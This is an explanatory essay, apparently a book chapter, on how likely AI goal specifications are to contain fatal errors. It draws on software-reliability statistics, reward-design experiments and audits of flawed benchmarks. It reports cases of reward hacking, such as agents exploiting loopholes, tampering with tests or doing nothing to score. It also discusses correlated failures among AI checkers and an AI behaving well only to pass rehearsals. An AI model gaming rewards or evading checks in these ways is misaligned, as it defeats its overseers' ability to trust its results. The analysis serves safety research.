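Jones's imaginary careful project ships with about 91 defects. His own total was 76, and he classed 14 of those as severe. If every severe defect is critical, *q* is about 0.18 and *qN* is about 16.8, so the chance of having no critical defects is about 1 in 20 million. A late release of the Space Shuttle's software had about one known error. With the same *q*, its chance of having no critical defects is about 83 percent.

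Small changes in the inputs have large effects because *qN* is in the exponent. Halving the number of defects in Jones's project would improve its odds from 1 in 20 million to about 1 in 4,400. The result for the Shuttle release is much less sensitive. In the strong form of the argument about AI goals, every defect is fatal (*q* = 1). Even then, systems that average one defect have a 37 percent chance of success, because some of them have none.

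These cases only illustrate the arithmetic. A severe bug in a business application is not a catastrophic error in an AI's goals, and nobody has measured *N* or *q* for goals. A system with 91 defects has a 90 percent chance of success only if no more than about 1 defect in 860 is critical. Software statistics don't show whether errors in an AI's goals would be fatal more or less often than that.

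### Projects of uneven quality

In the simple model, finding one critical defect in a system doesn't change the chance that it has others. In practice it usually raises that chance, because some teams are more careful than others and defects cluster. If the average project has 16.8 critical defects, some projects will have far more and others almost none.

A common way to allow for this is to let each project have its own expected number of critical defects, drawn from a gamma distribution whose average is *qN*. The number of critical defects then follows a *negative binomial* distribution, and the chance of none is

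(1 + *qN*/*k*)^(−*k*).

The number *k* describes how similar the projects are. When *k* is very large, they are all nearly alike and the formula gives the same answer as exp(−*qN*). When *k* is small, they differ widely. For Jones's project the results are:

| *k* | Chance of no critical defect |
|---|---|
| Very large (identical projects) | 1 in 20 million |
| 5 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 2 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 5.6% |
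| 0.5 | 17% |

The average number of critical defects is the same in every row. With *k* at 0.5, about one project in five has an expected number below one, and one in twenty has an expected number above 64. That best fifth of projects accounts for about 85 percent of the successes. The 17 percent is therefore the chance of success when a project's quality is unknown, and the chance for any particular project may be much higher or lower.

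The value 0.5 is arbitrary, and nobody has estimated *k* for AI goals. But doubt about the other inputs has a similar effect. If there is a 10 percent chance that almost no errors in an AI's goals are critical, the overall chance of success is at least about 10 percent, however bad the odds are otherwise. A forecast of 1 in 20 million therefore requires near certainty about *N*, *q* and the independence of defects, as well as a high defect count.

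### Defects that almost never cause a failure

Both formulas assume that a system with a critical defect will fail, but the Shuttle's first flight succeeded because nothing triggered its potentially fatal errors. To allow for this, let *r* be the chance that conditions during the critical try trigger a given critical defect. The chance of success in the simple model becomes exp(−*qrN*).

The best-known data on how often defects cause failures come from Ed Adams's 1984 study of nine of IBM's most widely used products. He traced each failure in several years of reports to its origin. *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) groups his results by the average time one user would wait for a defect to cause a failure.

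| Average time to a failure, for one user | Share of defects | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

More than 60 percent of the defects were in the two classes whose defects led to failures least often, and these classes caused about 3 percent of the failures. The two classes whose defects led to failures most often contained 1.4 percent of the defects and caused more than half of the failures. The pattern was almost the same in all nine products. IBM could learn about a defect that causes one failure in 5,000 years only because thousands of customers were running the same program.

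If the severe defects in Jones's project caused failures at the frequencies Adams found, each would have on average a 0.75 percent chance of causing a failure within a year. The project would then have an 88 percent chance of running for a year without a severe failure, although its chance of containing no severe defect would still be 1 in 20 million. Over ten years without repairs, the chance of avoiding a severe failure would fall to about 46 percent. These estimates assume that severe defects are as likely as others to cause failures, which Adams's figures do not show.

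Adams also found that most of the failures came from mistakes programmers made while fixing earlier failures. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite his study as evidence that some large systems eventually stop improving, because each new fix is as likely to reduce the program's reliability as to increase it. Leaving a 5,000-year defect alone may be safer for an ordinary user than repairing it.

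### Searching for rare conditions

Adams's figures are reassuring only if the system will run in similar conditions. A failure rate depends on how people use a program as well as on the program itself. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. IBM's customers were trying to get their work done, so they met a rare combination of conditions only by accident.

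An attacker tries to create those conditions, as the researchers who attacked qmail did. If the attacker can find and reach a defect, *r* is close to 1, however rarely the defect would cause trouble in normal use. If that were true of every severe defect in Jones's project, the chance of success would fall from 88 percent back to 1 in 20 million.

A system that searches for the highest score can have the same effect without hostile intent. Suppose a scoring rule is correct for all but one of a million possible plans, and mistakenly gives that plan the highest score. Someone who picks at random has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing it, but a system that compares all million plans will choose it every time. The better the system searches, the less the rarity of the error protects people.

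This does not apply to every error. If the rule had scored the plan too low, the system would have avoided it, and some plans with mistakenly high scores may be impossible to carry out. So *r* may be close to 1 for errors that give a high score to a bad outcome the system can achieve, and much lower for others.

Adams's data also influenced advice about testing. Cobb and Mills recommend choosing tests at random from the ways people are expected to use a program, so that testers find the most frequent failures first. They calculated that this is about 21 times as effective at lengthening the average time between failures as trying to test every path through the code. The advice suits a typewriter or a database, but tests based on normal use would miss many of the defects that matter most in a system that searches for rare conditions.

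Rare failures also become common when many copies of a system are running. If a million copies of an AI system had a defect that made each copy fail once every 5,000 years, they would produce about 200 failures a year. Developers could learn from the first failure if it were harmless enough to survive.

### What failure-free testing can show

Testers cannot see a system's failure rate directly, but they can run it and see whether it fails. Suppose it fails at random at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is exp(−λ*t*). To have 99 percent confidence that the rate is below one failure per billion hours, testers have to run the system for so long that if it failed at exactly that rate, it would have only a 1 percent chance of getting through the test:

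1. exp(−*t*/1,000,000,000) = 0.01
2. *t* = 1,000,000,000 × ln(100)
3. *t* ≈ 4.6 billion hours

For a single copy, that is about 525,000 years.

US aviation rules call for fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours in civil transport aircraft, although they exclude software faults from that figure. According to Littlewood and Strigini, a critical system that just met this standard would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The National Research Council concluded that testing could not demonstrate such a low failure rate for the Shuttle's software, because the tests would take much longer than the software's lifetime.

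*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examines possible shortcuts, such as testing many copies at once. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, a single copy would run for about 1.1 million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies, testers would still wait an average of 114 years.

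Another shortcut is to measure how quickly a program improves as programmers remove bugs, and assume the trend will continue. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98 percent to 0.08 percent after half a dozen bugs were removed. Even if the program kept improving at that rate, testers would have to find 23 bugs to meet the one-in-a-billion requirement for a ten-hour mission, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Testing gets slower because the defects that cause frequent failures appear first. In data that Littlewood and Strigini report for a military-style command and control system, total testing time increased almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure increased less than fourfold.

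A system that acts rarely needs much less testing. If it makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives about 1.3 years of testing for the same requirement. They warn that realistic tests usually take longer, and that somebody has to determine whether each answer is right. Judging the answers may be the hardest part of testing an AI's goals.

A first critical try may be closer to a single decision than to a billion hours of flight. To show with 99 percent confidence that the try's chance of failure is below 1 percent, developers would need 459 independent rehearsals without a failure, or 44 to show that it is below 10 percent. Developers could run that many, provided the rehearsals resemble the real attempt and the AI does not behave well merely to pass them.

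Littlewood and Strigini instead ask how much confidence someone should have in a system after seeing it work. They use Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a prior belief and revises it as evidence comes in. For someone who begins with no opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for *t* hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another *t* hours. So 1,000 hours without a failure is a reason to expect about 1,000 more, and anyone who expects a million must have had some other reason beforehand.

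That reason might be the record of the people or methods that produced the system. If a method has succeeded in all of its *n* previous uses, and the observer started with no opinion, the chance that it will succeed next time is

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

After 20 safe AI systems in a row, this formula gives a 95.5 percent chance that the next one will be safe, or about a 1 in 22 chance that it won't. Littlewood and Strigini think the formula is probably too optimistic, because a new product is rarely as similar to its predecessors as the formula assumes. The first AI able to do irreversible harm would be an obvious example. They also found that combining a good record with long testing and careful design would raise confidence somewhat, but not nearly enough for the strictest requirements.

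Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by designing systems that don't depend on such reliable software. Guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry told designers never to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so power stations also needed separate protection. Testing can confirm a failure rate that low. This approach works for AI only as long as something outside the AI can limit the damage when it fails.

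### Relying on several programs

If one program isn't reliable enough, engineers can use *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the program separately and the resulting programs vote. Suppose each of three programs has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on a given run, and the system fails when at least two of them fail together. If they fail independently, the system has about a 3 in a trillion chance of failing on each run. At one run per second, Butler and Finelli calculate about a 1 in 100 million chance of failure per hour. Without independence, the hourly chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

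Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for part of an imaginary missile defense system. The program had to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

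Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced only about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and students at different universities made the same mistakes.

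One shared fault concerned whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 180 degrees if that point is between the other two and zero if it is at one end. More than one student forgot one of these cases. The students had not copied one another, but they had found the same part of the problem difficult. Littlewood and Strigini explain that one program's failure on an input is evidence that the input is hard, so another program is more likely to fail on it too.

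Knight and Leveson acknowledge the experiment's limits. It covered a single problem, the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and most of the students had little professional experience. However, the programmer with the most experience of similar systems made several of the same mistakes as the others. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may help less than it would if the programs failed independently, not that voting is useless.

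Independence would also be very hard to prove for more reliable programs. Butler and Finelli describe a case in which each program fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the programs were independent, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if they failed together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably not reveal it.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Each of 23 models from several companies wrote the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those programs never failed on the million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

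The most common mistake again involved geometry. Some programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Systems from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

Voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have averaged less than one failure. Voting was very good at correcting unusual mistakes. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, while the worst group failed on only 419. But voting could not correct a mistake that two members of a group shared.

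AI models make similar mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often chose the same answer when both were wrong, and that more accurate models did so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority did not always choose it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic shared some confident mistakes, though the sample was small.

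These results matter for any plan to have several AI systems check another system's goals. Suppose each checker misses 10 percent of fatal errors. If their misses were independent, five checkers would all miss the same error once in 100,000 cases. But if half of the errors each checker misses are missed by all of them, the five will miss about 5 percent, which is 5,000 times as many. Adding more checkers of the same kind would hardly reduce that figure.

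Knight and Leveson had corrected their specification after an earlier experiment and did not think it had caused any of the shared faults they examined. But a mistake in it could have misled the reference program as well as the other 27. According to Knight and Leveson, hardware engineers work out how the parts of their backup systems could fail together and change the designs to make that less likely, rather than relying on chance to make the systems different.

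## Experiments on writing reward functions

In one experiment, 30 people with training in the field each spent an hour writing a reward function for a very simple task, and 16 of them ended with one that was wrong. This error rate, like most published ones, was measured after revision. A few studies come closer to measuring first attempts, because people or AI models wrote the reward function before any system had trained on it. Many of those reward functions also worked badly.

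### How a reward function drives training

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes an action, the reward function scores the result, and this repeats until the attempt ends. The sum of the scores, commonly with later ones counted slightly less, is the attempt's *return*. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that tend to lead to higher returns become more likely, and the agent tries again, often many thousands of times. The algorithm has no other information about what the developers want, so if unwanted behavior has the highest return, better training makes that behavior more likely.

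### The Hungry-Thirsty experiment

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward function in the past year. Twenty-two (92 percent) had refined it by trial and error, usually by watching the trained agent and changing the reward. Only four had seen no poor behavior after training, and seven had seen the agent exploit a loophole. This suggests that few first versions were good enough, although 11 respondents had also changed the learning algorithm or its settings, so the reward was not always the problem.

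The researchers then gave 30 people, mostly graduate students, a task called Hungry-Thirsty. An agent spends 200 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, it cannot eat while thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to spend as few steps as possible hungry. Participants chose a reward for each of four conditions: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

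The instructions practically contain a correct answer, which is to give 1 point for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise. All the available learning algorithms could learn from that reward function, but 97 percent of participants added rewards or penalties to guide the agent, a practice called *reward shaping*.

Booth and colleagues graded the final versions by calculating the best behavior under each one and checking whether it kept the agent fed as well as the correct reward would. Of the 30 versions, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners.

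The main cause was that participants judged each condition separately, while the algorithm maximizes the sum of rewards. In their spoken comments, 83 percent ranked the conditions by how good they were, and only 30 percent considered how rewards would add up. One participant ranked having neither need best, followed by being only hungry, being only thirsty, and having both needs, and assigned them rewards of 1, 0.3, −0.35 and −1.

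Each number looks sensible. But suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the smaller of the study's two grids. On a fairly lucky trip, the agent eats for ten steps before it becomes thirsty:

| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, only hungry | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Eat, neither hungry nor thirsty | 10 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1.0 | −9.0 |
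| Whole trip | 28 | | 3.7 |

An agent that stays at the water and drinks for the same 28 steps earns 28 × 0.3 = 8.4, or about 5.1 if it still becomes thirsty now and then. Both are more than the 3.7 it would earn by making the trip to eat, so a well-trained agent never goes. Under the correct reward, the trip would earn 10 and staying would earn nothing.

When the food is only three steps away, the participant's rewards work, because the trip earns 0.9 + 10 − 3 = 7.9 in 16 steps, while staying earns at most 4.8. Testing only that layout would not have exposed the mistake. The food and water moved to random corners each time a participant trained a new agent, so someone who trained three agents, the required minimum, had about a 30 percent chance of never seeing the opposite-corner layout.

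The 53 percent failure rate is for final versions. Participants tried 4.1 different reward functions on average, with a graph of the agent's true score on the screen. Booth and colleagues do not report how many first versions were correct. Probably fewer were correct than among the final versions, since all but two participants changed their rewards and half of them pointed out an error of their own before doing so.

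Revising a reward could also make it worse, like the bad fixes in Jones's data. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had rejected a version that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one standard learning algorithm. One participant replaced a reward that scored about 138,000 over a long training run with another that scored about 1,000.

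### Rewards for self-driving cars

Published research projects had more time and harder tasks. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on training self-driving cars by reinforcement learning, and studied ten of them in detail. They devised eight "sanity checks". Two of these look for outcomes that the reward omits or counts twice. The other six gave these results:

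| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping | The reward encourages a driving habit, such as keeping to the center of the lane | 13 of 19 papers |
| Order of preference | Crashing halfway scores higher than staying parked | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Tolerance of risk | Driving scores higher than staying parked even at a drunk teenager's crash rate | 9 of 9 rewards |
| Loopholes | The trained car exploits the reward | No catastrophic case, one mild one |
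| Design process | The designers adjusted the reward by trial and error | 8 of 8 teams that described their process |
| Description | The paper omits part of the training problem | 9 of 10 papers |

A reward function can prefer a crash without anyone intending it. If it gives 1 point per meter and subtracts 100 for a collision, a car that crashes after 500 meters earns 400, and a parked car earns nothing. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for a drunk teenager. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.)

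These defects need not cause failures. An agent that has learned to drive well can get more reward by finishing the trip, so it may never face a choice between crashing and staying parked. A designer might also keep the crash penalty low on purpose, because a high one can teach an unskilled agent not to move. Knox and colleagues answer that designers could start with a low penalty and raise it as the driving improves.

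Every reward function whose history is known had already been revised, so this review gives no first-attempt rate either. Knox and colleagues suspect they found no catastrophic loopholes because the designers would have noticed and closed them through trial and error. If so, revision removed the errors that showed up in test drives and left others in place. Outsiders would have had trouble finding the remaining errors, because only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function and the other settings that define the task. Knox and colleagues had to get the missing details from the authors.

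### Judging a reward before training

Reading a reward function seems much less effective than the formal inspections in Jones's hypothetical careful project. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked 11 practitioners to choose the better of two ready-made rewards for Hungry-Thirsty. Seeing only the numbers, the practitioners chose correctly 65 percent of the time, and six of the 11 did no better than guessing. The pairs were hard because the researchers had looked for rewards with the mistake of judging conditions separately.

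Practitioners chose correctly 93 percent of the time when they also saw an alignment score, which compares how a reward function and a person rank the same outcomes. If there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs on which they agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, a reward function might give a car 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90 percent chance of a safe trip and a 10 percent chance of a crash is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points on average, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would prefer to stay parked. If they agree with the reward function on the other five pairs among these four options, the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The method depends on someone having ranked the outcomes correctly.

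Writing a reward function is harder than choosing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, by Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. They saw 15 pairs of video clips, learned which landing in each pair an expert preferred, and could check each clip's score whenever they changed the weights. They changed the weights more than 40 times on average, but no agent trained on any version until they had finished.

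Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a first critical try, because participants could prepare thoroughly but could not learn from a real attempt. Agents trained on the rewards of the five unaided participants landed on the pad 20 percent of the time on average, compared with 63 percent for the six participants who also saw the alignment score. The unaided group's standard error was 20 percentage points, about the largest possible for five people with that average. This implies that one reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did.

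AI models also have trouble writing rewards without a trial run. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, had Google's Gemini 3 write rewards for pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and highway driving. Rewards written from an extremely detailed description of the goal were often no better than those written with no description. It worked better to ask for choices between imagined outcomes, such as few critical cases under a long lockdown or more cases under looser rules, and then fit the reward's weights to the answers. The main measure was again agreement with the correct ranking of outcomes, so the results do not show how often a system trained this way would behave well.

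First drafts by the same model can also differ widely in quality. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a language model that wrote eight rewards for a robot arm that had to press a button. All eight passed the checks for coding errors. After training, the arm succeeded 89 percent of the time with the best reward and never with the worst.

### What revision repairs

For *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) had 14 robotics experts design rewards for a simulated car changing lanes. The experts worked in four rounds, and in each round after the first they revised the reward to handle another traffic situation. The researchers compared three ways of choosing that situation: at random, by how crowded the road was, or by how much the expert's answer would reveal about what they wanted. The last method led to the fewest violations, such as collisions or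 driving off the road, in situations the experts had not seen.

Each method had the same number of rounds, so the difference came from the choice of tests. Tests on crowded roads tended to repeat problems the experts had already solved, while some on nearly empty roads exposed new errors. The study had no correct reward to compare the designs with, so it could not measure what share of them was wrong in the first or last round.

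Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, started from four rewards with known flaws:

| Task | Flaw in the reward | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic restrictions | Ignored the political cost of lockdowns | Kept strict rules when few people were infected |
| Insulin doses | Put the cost of treatment first | Sacrificed the patient's health to save money |
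| Highway traffic | Measured average speed | Blocked an on-ramp so other cars could not merge |
| Watering tomatoes | Counted tomatoes that looked watered | Went to a spot from which they all looked watered |

Their method has a judge choose the better of two behaviors, the agent's and a second agent's, and uses these choices to learn a correction that mainly lowers rewards that were too high. In all four tasks, the repaired reward led to better behavior than the second agent's, so a badly flawed reward may need only a modest correction. But the judge was simulated and knew the correct reward, and the agent had to act on the flawed reward before anyone could see what to correct. In the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse, which suggests that some error remained. The researchers chose these rewards because they were flawed, so the study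 doesn't measure how often first attempts fail.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tests automated systems in which a language model writes a reward function, an agent trains on it, and the model revises it after seeing the results. On seven of ten robot-arm tasks, choosing the best of 16 first drafts worked about as well as using some of the 16 attempts for revisions, while revision helped on the other three. With either method, an agent had to train on every draft before anyone could tell which was best.

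High scores after revision did not guarantee good behavior. Two of the researchers rated 257 video clips of trained agents. The agent largely achieved its task in 75 clips, but in 11 of these (15 percent) they found the way it did so very unnatural. One simulated robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, although at one point it pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

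Revision did not make the rewards more like the benchmarks' own reward functions either. Over five rounds, the difference shrank significantly in only one of 40 combinations of method and task, and grew in ten. Revising a reward to raise a score does not correct errors that don't lower the score. A larger difference does not prove that a reward got worse, however, because some of the benchmarks' rewards were flawed. For example, a simulated humanoid could earn most of the reward for walking by hopping while facing backward.

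### From small tasks to larger goals

Experiments this small give only rough error rates. If 16 of 30 people fail, the true failure rate for similar people could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 70 percent. In the landing task, one of the five unaided participants succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 4 to 62 percent.

It is also unclear whether failure rates would rise or fall for larger goals. In the Hungry-Thirsty experiment, 8 of 12 participants failed on the larger grid and 8 of 18 on the smaller one, but a gap that size would arise by chance about one time in five. Participants had an hour, were paid $40 and had little reason to worry about mistakes. A company building a system that could do irreversible harm would presumably assign more people and more time. It probably wouldn't set the whole goal by choosing a few numbers, since developers now often train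 a reward function on people's judgments.

These tasks also leave out much of the difficulty of specifying an AI's goals. Researchers could count the wrong answers in Hungry-Thirsty because they knew the goal and had told it to the participants, so the experiment measures how well people turn a known goal into numbers. With a goal such as acting in people's interests, developers could also be mistaken about the goal itself, and they would have no known right answer to check against. The experiments also don't show what share of mistakes would be catastrophic, because a mistake that makes an agent drink water all day leaves it useless but harmless.

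The experiments show that a simple goal can be hard to specify. Like Deep Blue's victory condition, the goal of Hungry-Thirsty can be stated in a sentence, yet more than half of the participants got it wrong by adding to it. At Hales's rate of one bug per hundred lines for commercial software, four lines of code would contain a bug about 4 percent of the time, whereas the four numbers in a reward function were wrong 53 percent of the time, after revision. Bugs and reward functions are judged by different standards, but defect density would still have been a very poor guide to this error rate, because the difficulty came from how the numbers add up over 200 steps, which the length of the specification does not reflect.

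## Faulty objectives found in AI training and testing

AI companies and researchers also get objectives wrong in their own work, even though they have far more time and money than the participants in reward-writing experiments. The clearest count comes from a popular set of coding problems, at least 16 percent of which were faulty although three experts had checked each one. Companies have also disclosed errors that they eventually noticed in the rewards used to train language models, but nobody can count the errors that went unnoticed or undisclosed.

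### An audit of coding problems

A *grader* is a test, program or model that decides whether an AI's output counts as correct. A *benchmark* is a standard set of graded tasks for comparing AI systems. SWE-bench, one of the best known, takes its problems from real repairs to 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the repair, and writes its own repair. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen, one to check that the problem is gone and the other to check that everything else still works.

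The first version of SWE-bench had many faulty tests and vague problem descriptions, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of its problems. Three engineers examined each problem independently, and the best 500 became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

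The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138 problems, or 82:

- In 49 problems, the tests insisted on details that a correct repair did not need.
- In 26, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned.
- Seven had other flaws.

In one problem of the first kind, the tests required a function called "get_annotation". The description did not mention that name, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. In one problem of the second kind, the original programmers had fixed three issues at once. The tests checked all three fixes, but the description covered only one.

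OpenAI chose problems that its model often failed, so the 59.4 percent rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems were all sound, 82 of 500 would be faulty, or 16.4 percent. The true share is probably higher, since a model may solve a problem consistently only because the tests are too lenient. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier analysis in which AI systems passed the tests with incorrect repairs on 5.2 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified.

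A model that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 faulty ones would score 83.6 percent. The best published score had reached 80.9 percent by the time of the audit, so further gains were increasingly likely to come from faulty problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model recalled a detail from the project's public release notes and predicted that hidden tests would check for it. On such problems, a model's score depended more on knowledge of the expected answer than on programming ability.

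### Flaws in other benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues wrote a checklist for benchmarks that test AI *agents*, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with tools. It has two main requirements. A system should be able to complete a task only if it has the ability the task is meant to test, and the grader should pass an output only if the system really completed the task. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven violated the first requirement and seven violated the second. Some of the flaws had large effects on scores:

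| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Leaving everything unchanged counted as success on impossible requests | An agent that did nothing scored 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents could overwrite the tests | An agent could score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench | Tests varied the numbers in the input but not its shape or layout in memory | Scores about 31 points too high |
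| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after release and broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score 28 points too low |

A single bad rule can make a whole benchmark fail the checklist, so seven failed benchmarks out of ten does not mean that 70 percent of tasks are faulty. Zhu and colleagues did not pick the ten at random but selected them from benchmarks that leading AI companies used or that had won academic awards, so the makers of these benchmarks had probably taken more care than most.

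In another benchmark, which tests whether agents can break into websites, the checklist exposed two flaws during development. One grader looked for a "SLEEP" command in a database's log as proof that an attack had worked, but the command could appear there without running. Correcting this removed an overestimate of 32.5 percentage points. The other flaw let agents reach a forbidden server directly, without breaking into anything. The researchers had become suspicious when agents kept passing that test in trial runs.

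### When a grader sets the goal

Developers try to keep benchmarks out of training because a model that has seen the answers will get a misleading score. But they also train models on many other tasks with the same kinds of graders, and the grader's output becomes the reward. A flaw in one of these graders is therefore a defect in the goal specification. It is often a requirements error, because the grader works as specified but was designed to check the wrong thing.

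Suppose a developer trained an agent on τ-bench's airline tasks and gave it 1 point for each success. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on 35 percent of these tasks, so it would average 0.35 points per task, while an agent that did nothing would average 0.38. If these were the only two behaviors compared in training, the agent would learn to do nothing. A better algorithm would produce an agent that solves the requests it can and ignores the impossible ones. That agent would get a high score, but it would never tell a customer that a ticket could not be changed.

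Graders that are too lenient are more relevant to dangerous goals than graders that are too strict, but OpenAI's audit mostly counted the strict kind. A lenient grader can give the highest reward to a bad outcome, and a system that searches for high scores will tend to find that outcome. A strict grader withholds reward for good work, which wastes training or teaches the model to guess what the tests require.

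The harm from a flaw also depends on how many tasks it affects. The unmentioned function name spoils one problem, which would hardly affect a model trained on thousands of others. SWE-Lancer's flaw would reward tampering with tests on every task, so a model trained on it could learn to tamper with tests in general.

### A reversed sign in 2019

An early experiment at OpenAI shows how a coding mistake can reverse a goal. According to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers were training a language model to continue stories in a positive, happy way. People compared possible continuations, and a second model learned from their choices to give each continuation *y* a rating *r*(*y*). A penalty kept the model's writing close to ordinary English. With enough training, the model should produce each continuation with a probability proportional to

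ρ(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β),

where ρ(*y*) is how likely the original, untrained model was to write it and β is the strength of the penalty.

While reorganizing their code, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text by turning the penalty for unnatural English into a bonus, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty itself, so the model still wrote fluently while being optimized for the lowest ratings. In the formula, *r* became −*r* and ρ stayed the same. If two continuations were equally likely at first, with ratings of 1 and −1, and β was 0.5, the bug would have made the worse one about 55 times as likely as the better one, when training should have done the reverse.

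The researchers had told people to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the story's opening was innocent. They were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They later suggested letting any rater stop a training run, as workers on Toyota's assembly lines can stop production.

In the 2015 discussion of Cotton-Barratt's proposal, one commenter expected coding errors to produce mostly AI that crashes or talks nonsense. The 2019 bug was an exception, since it left the model's ability intact and reversed its goal. But this took two reversed signs, and the researchers agreed that gibberish was the usual result, so the commenter may still be right about most coding errors.

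The same project had a second, less famous problem, a requirements error. One model, trained on 60,000 human judgments to summarize news articles, copied whole sentences 98 percent of the time. The researchers had told raters to penalize inaccuracy and repetition but had not mentioned copying. Raters preferred this model's summaries to ones written by people 84 percent of the time. The researchers concluded that they had wanted the model to learn a different quality from the one raters were judging, and that they had failed to catch this during training. Copying did have one benefit, because copied sentences are usually true. In a sample of 30 of these summaries, 29 were accurate.

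### An update that flattered its users

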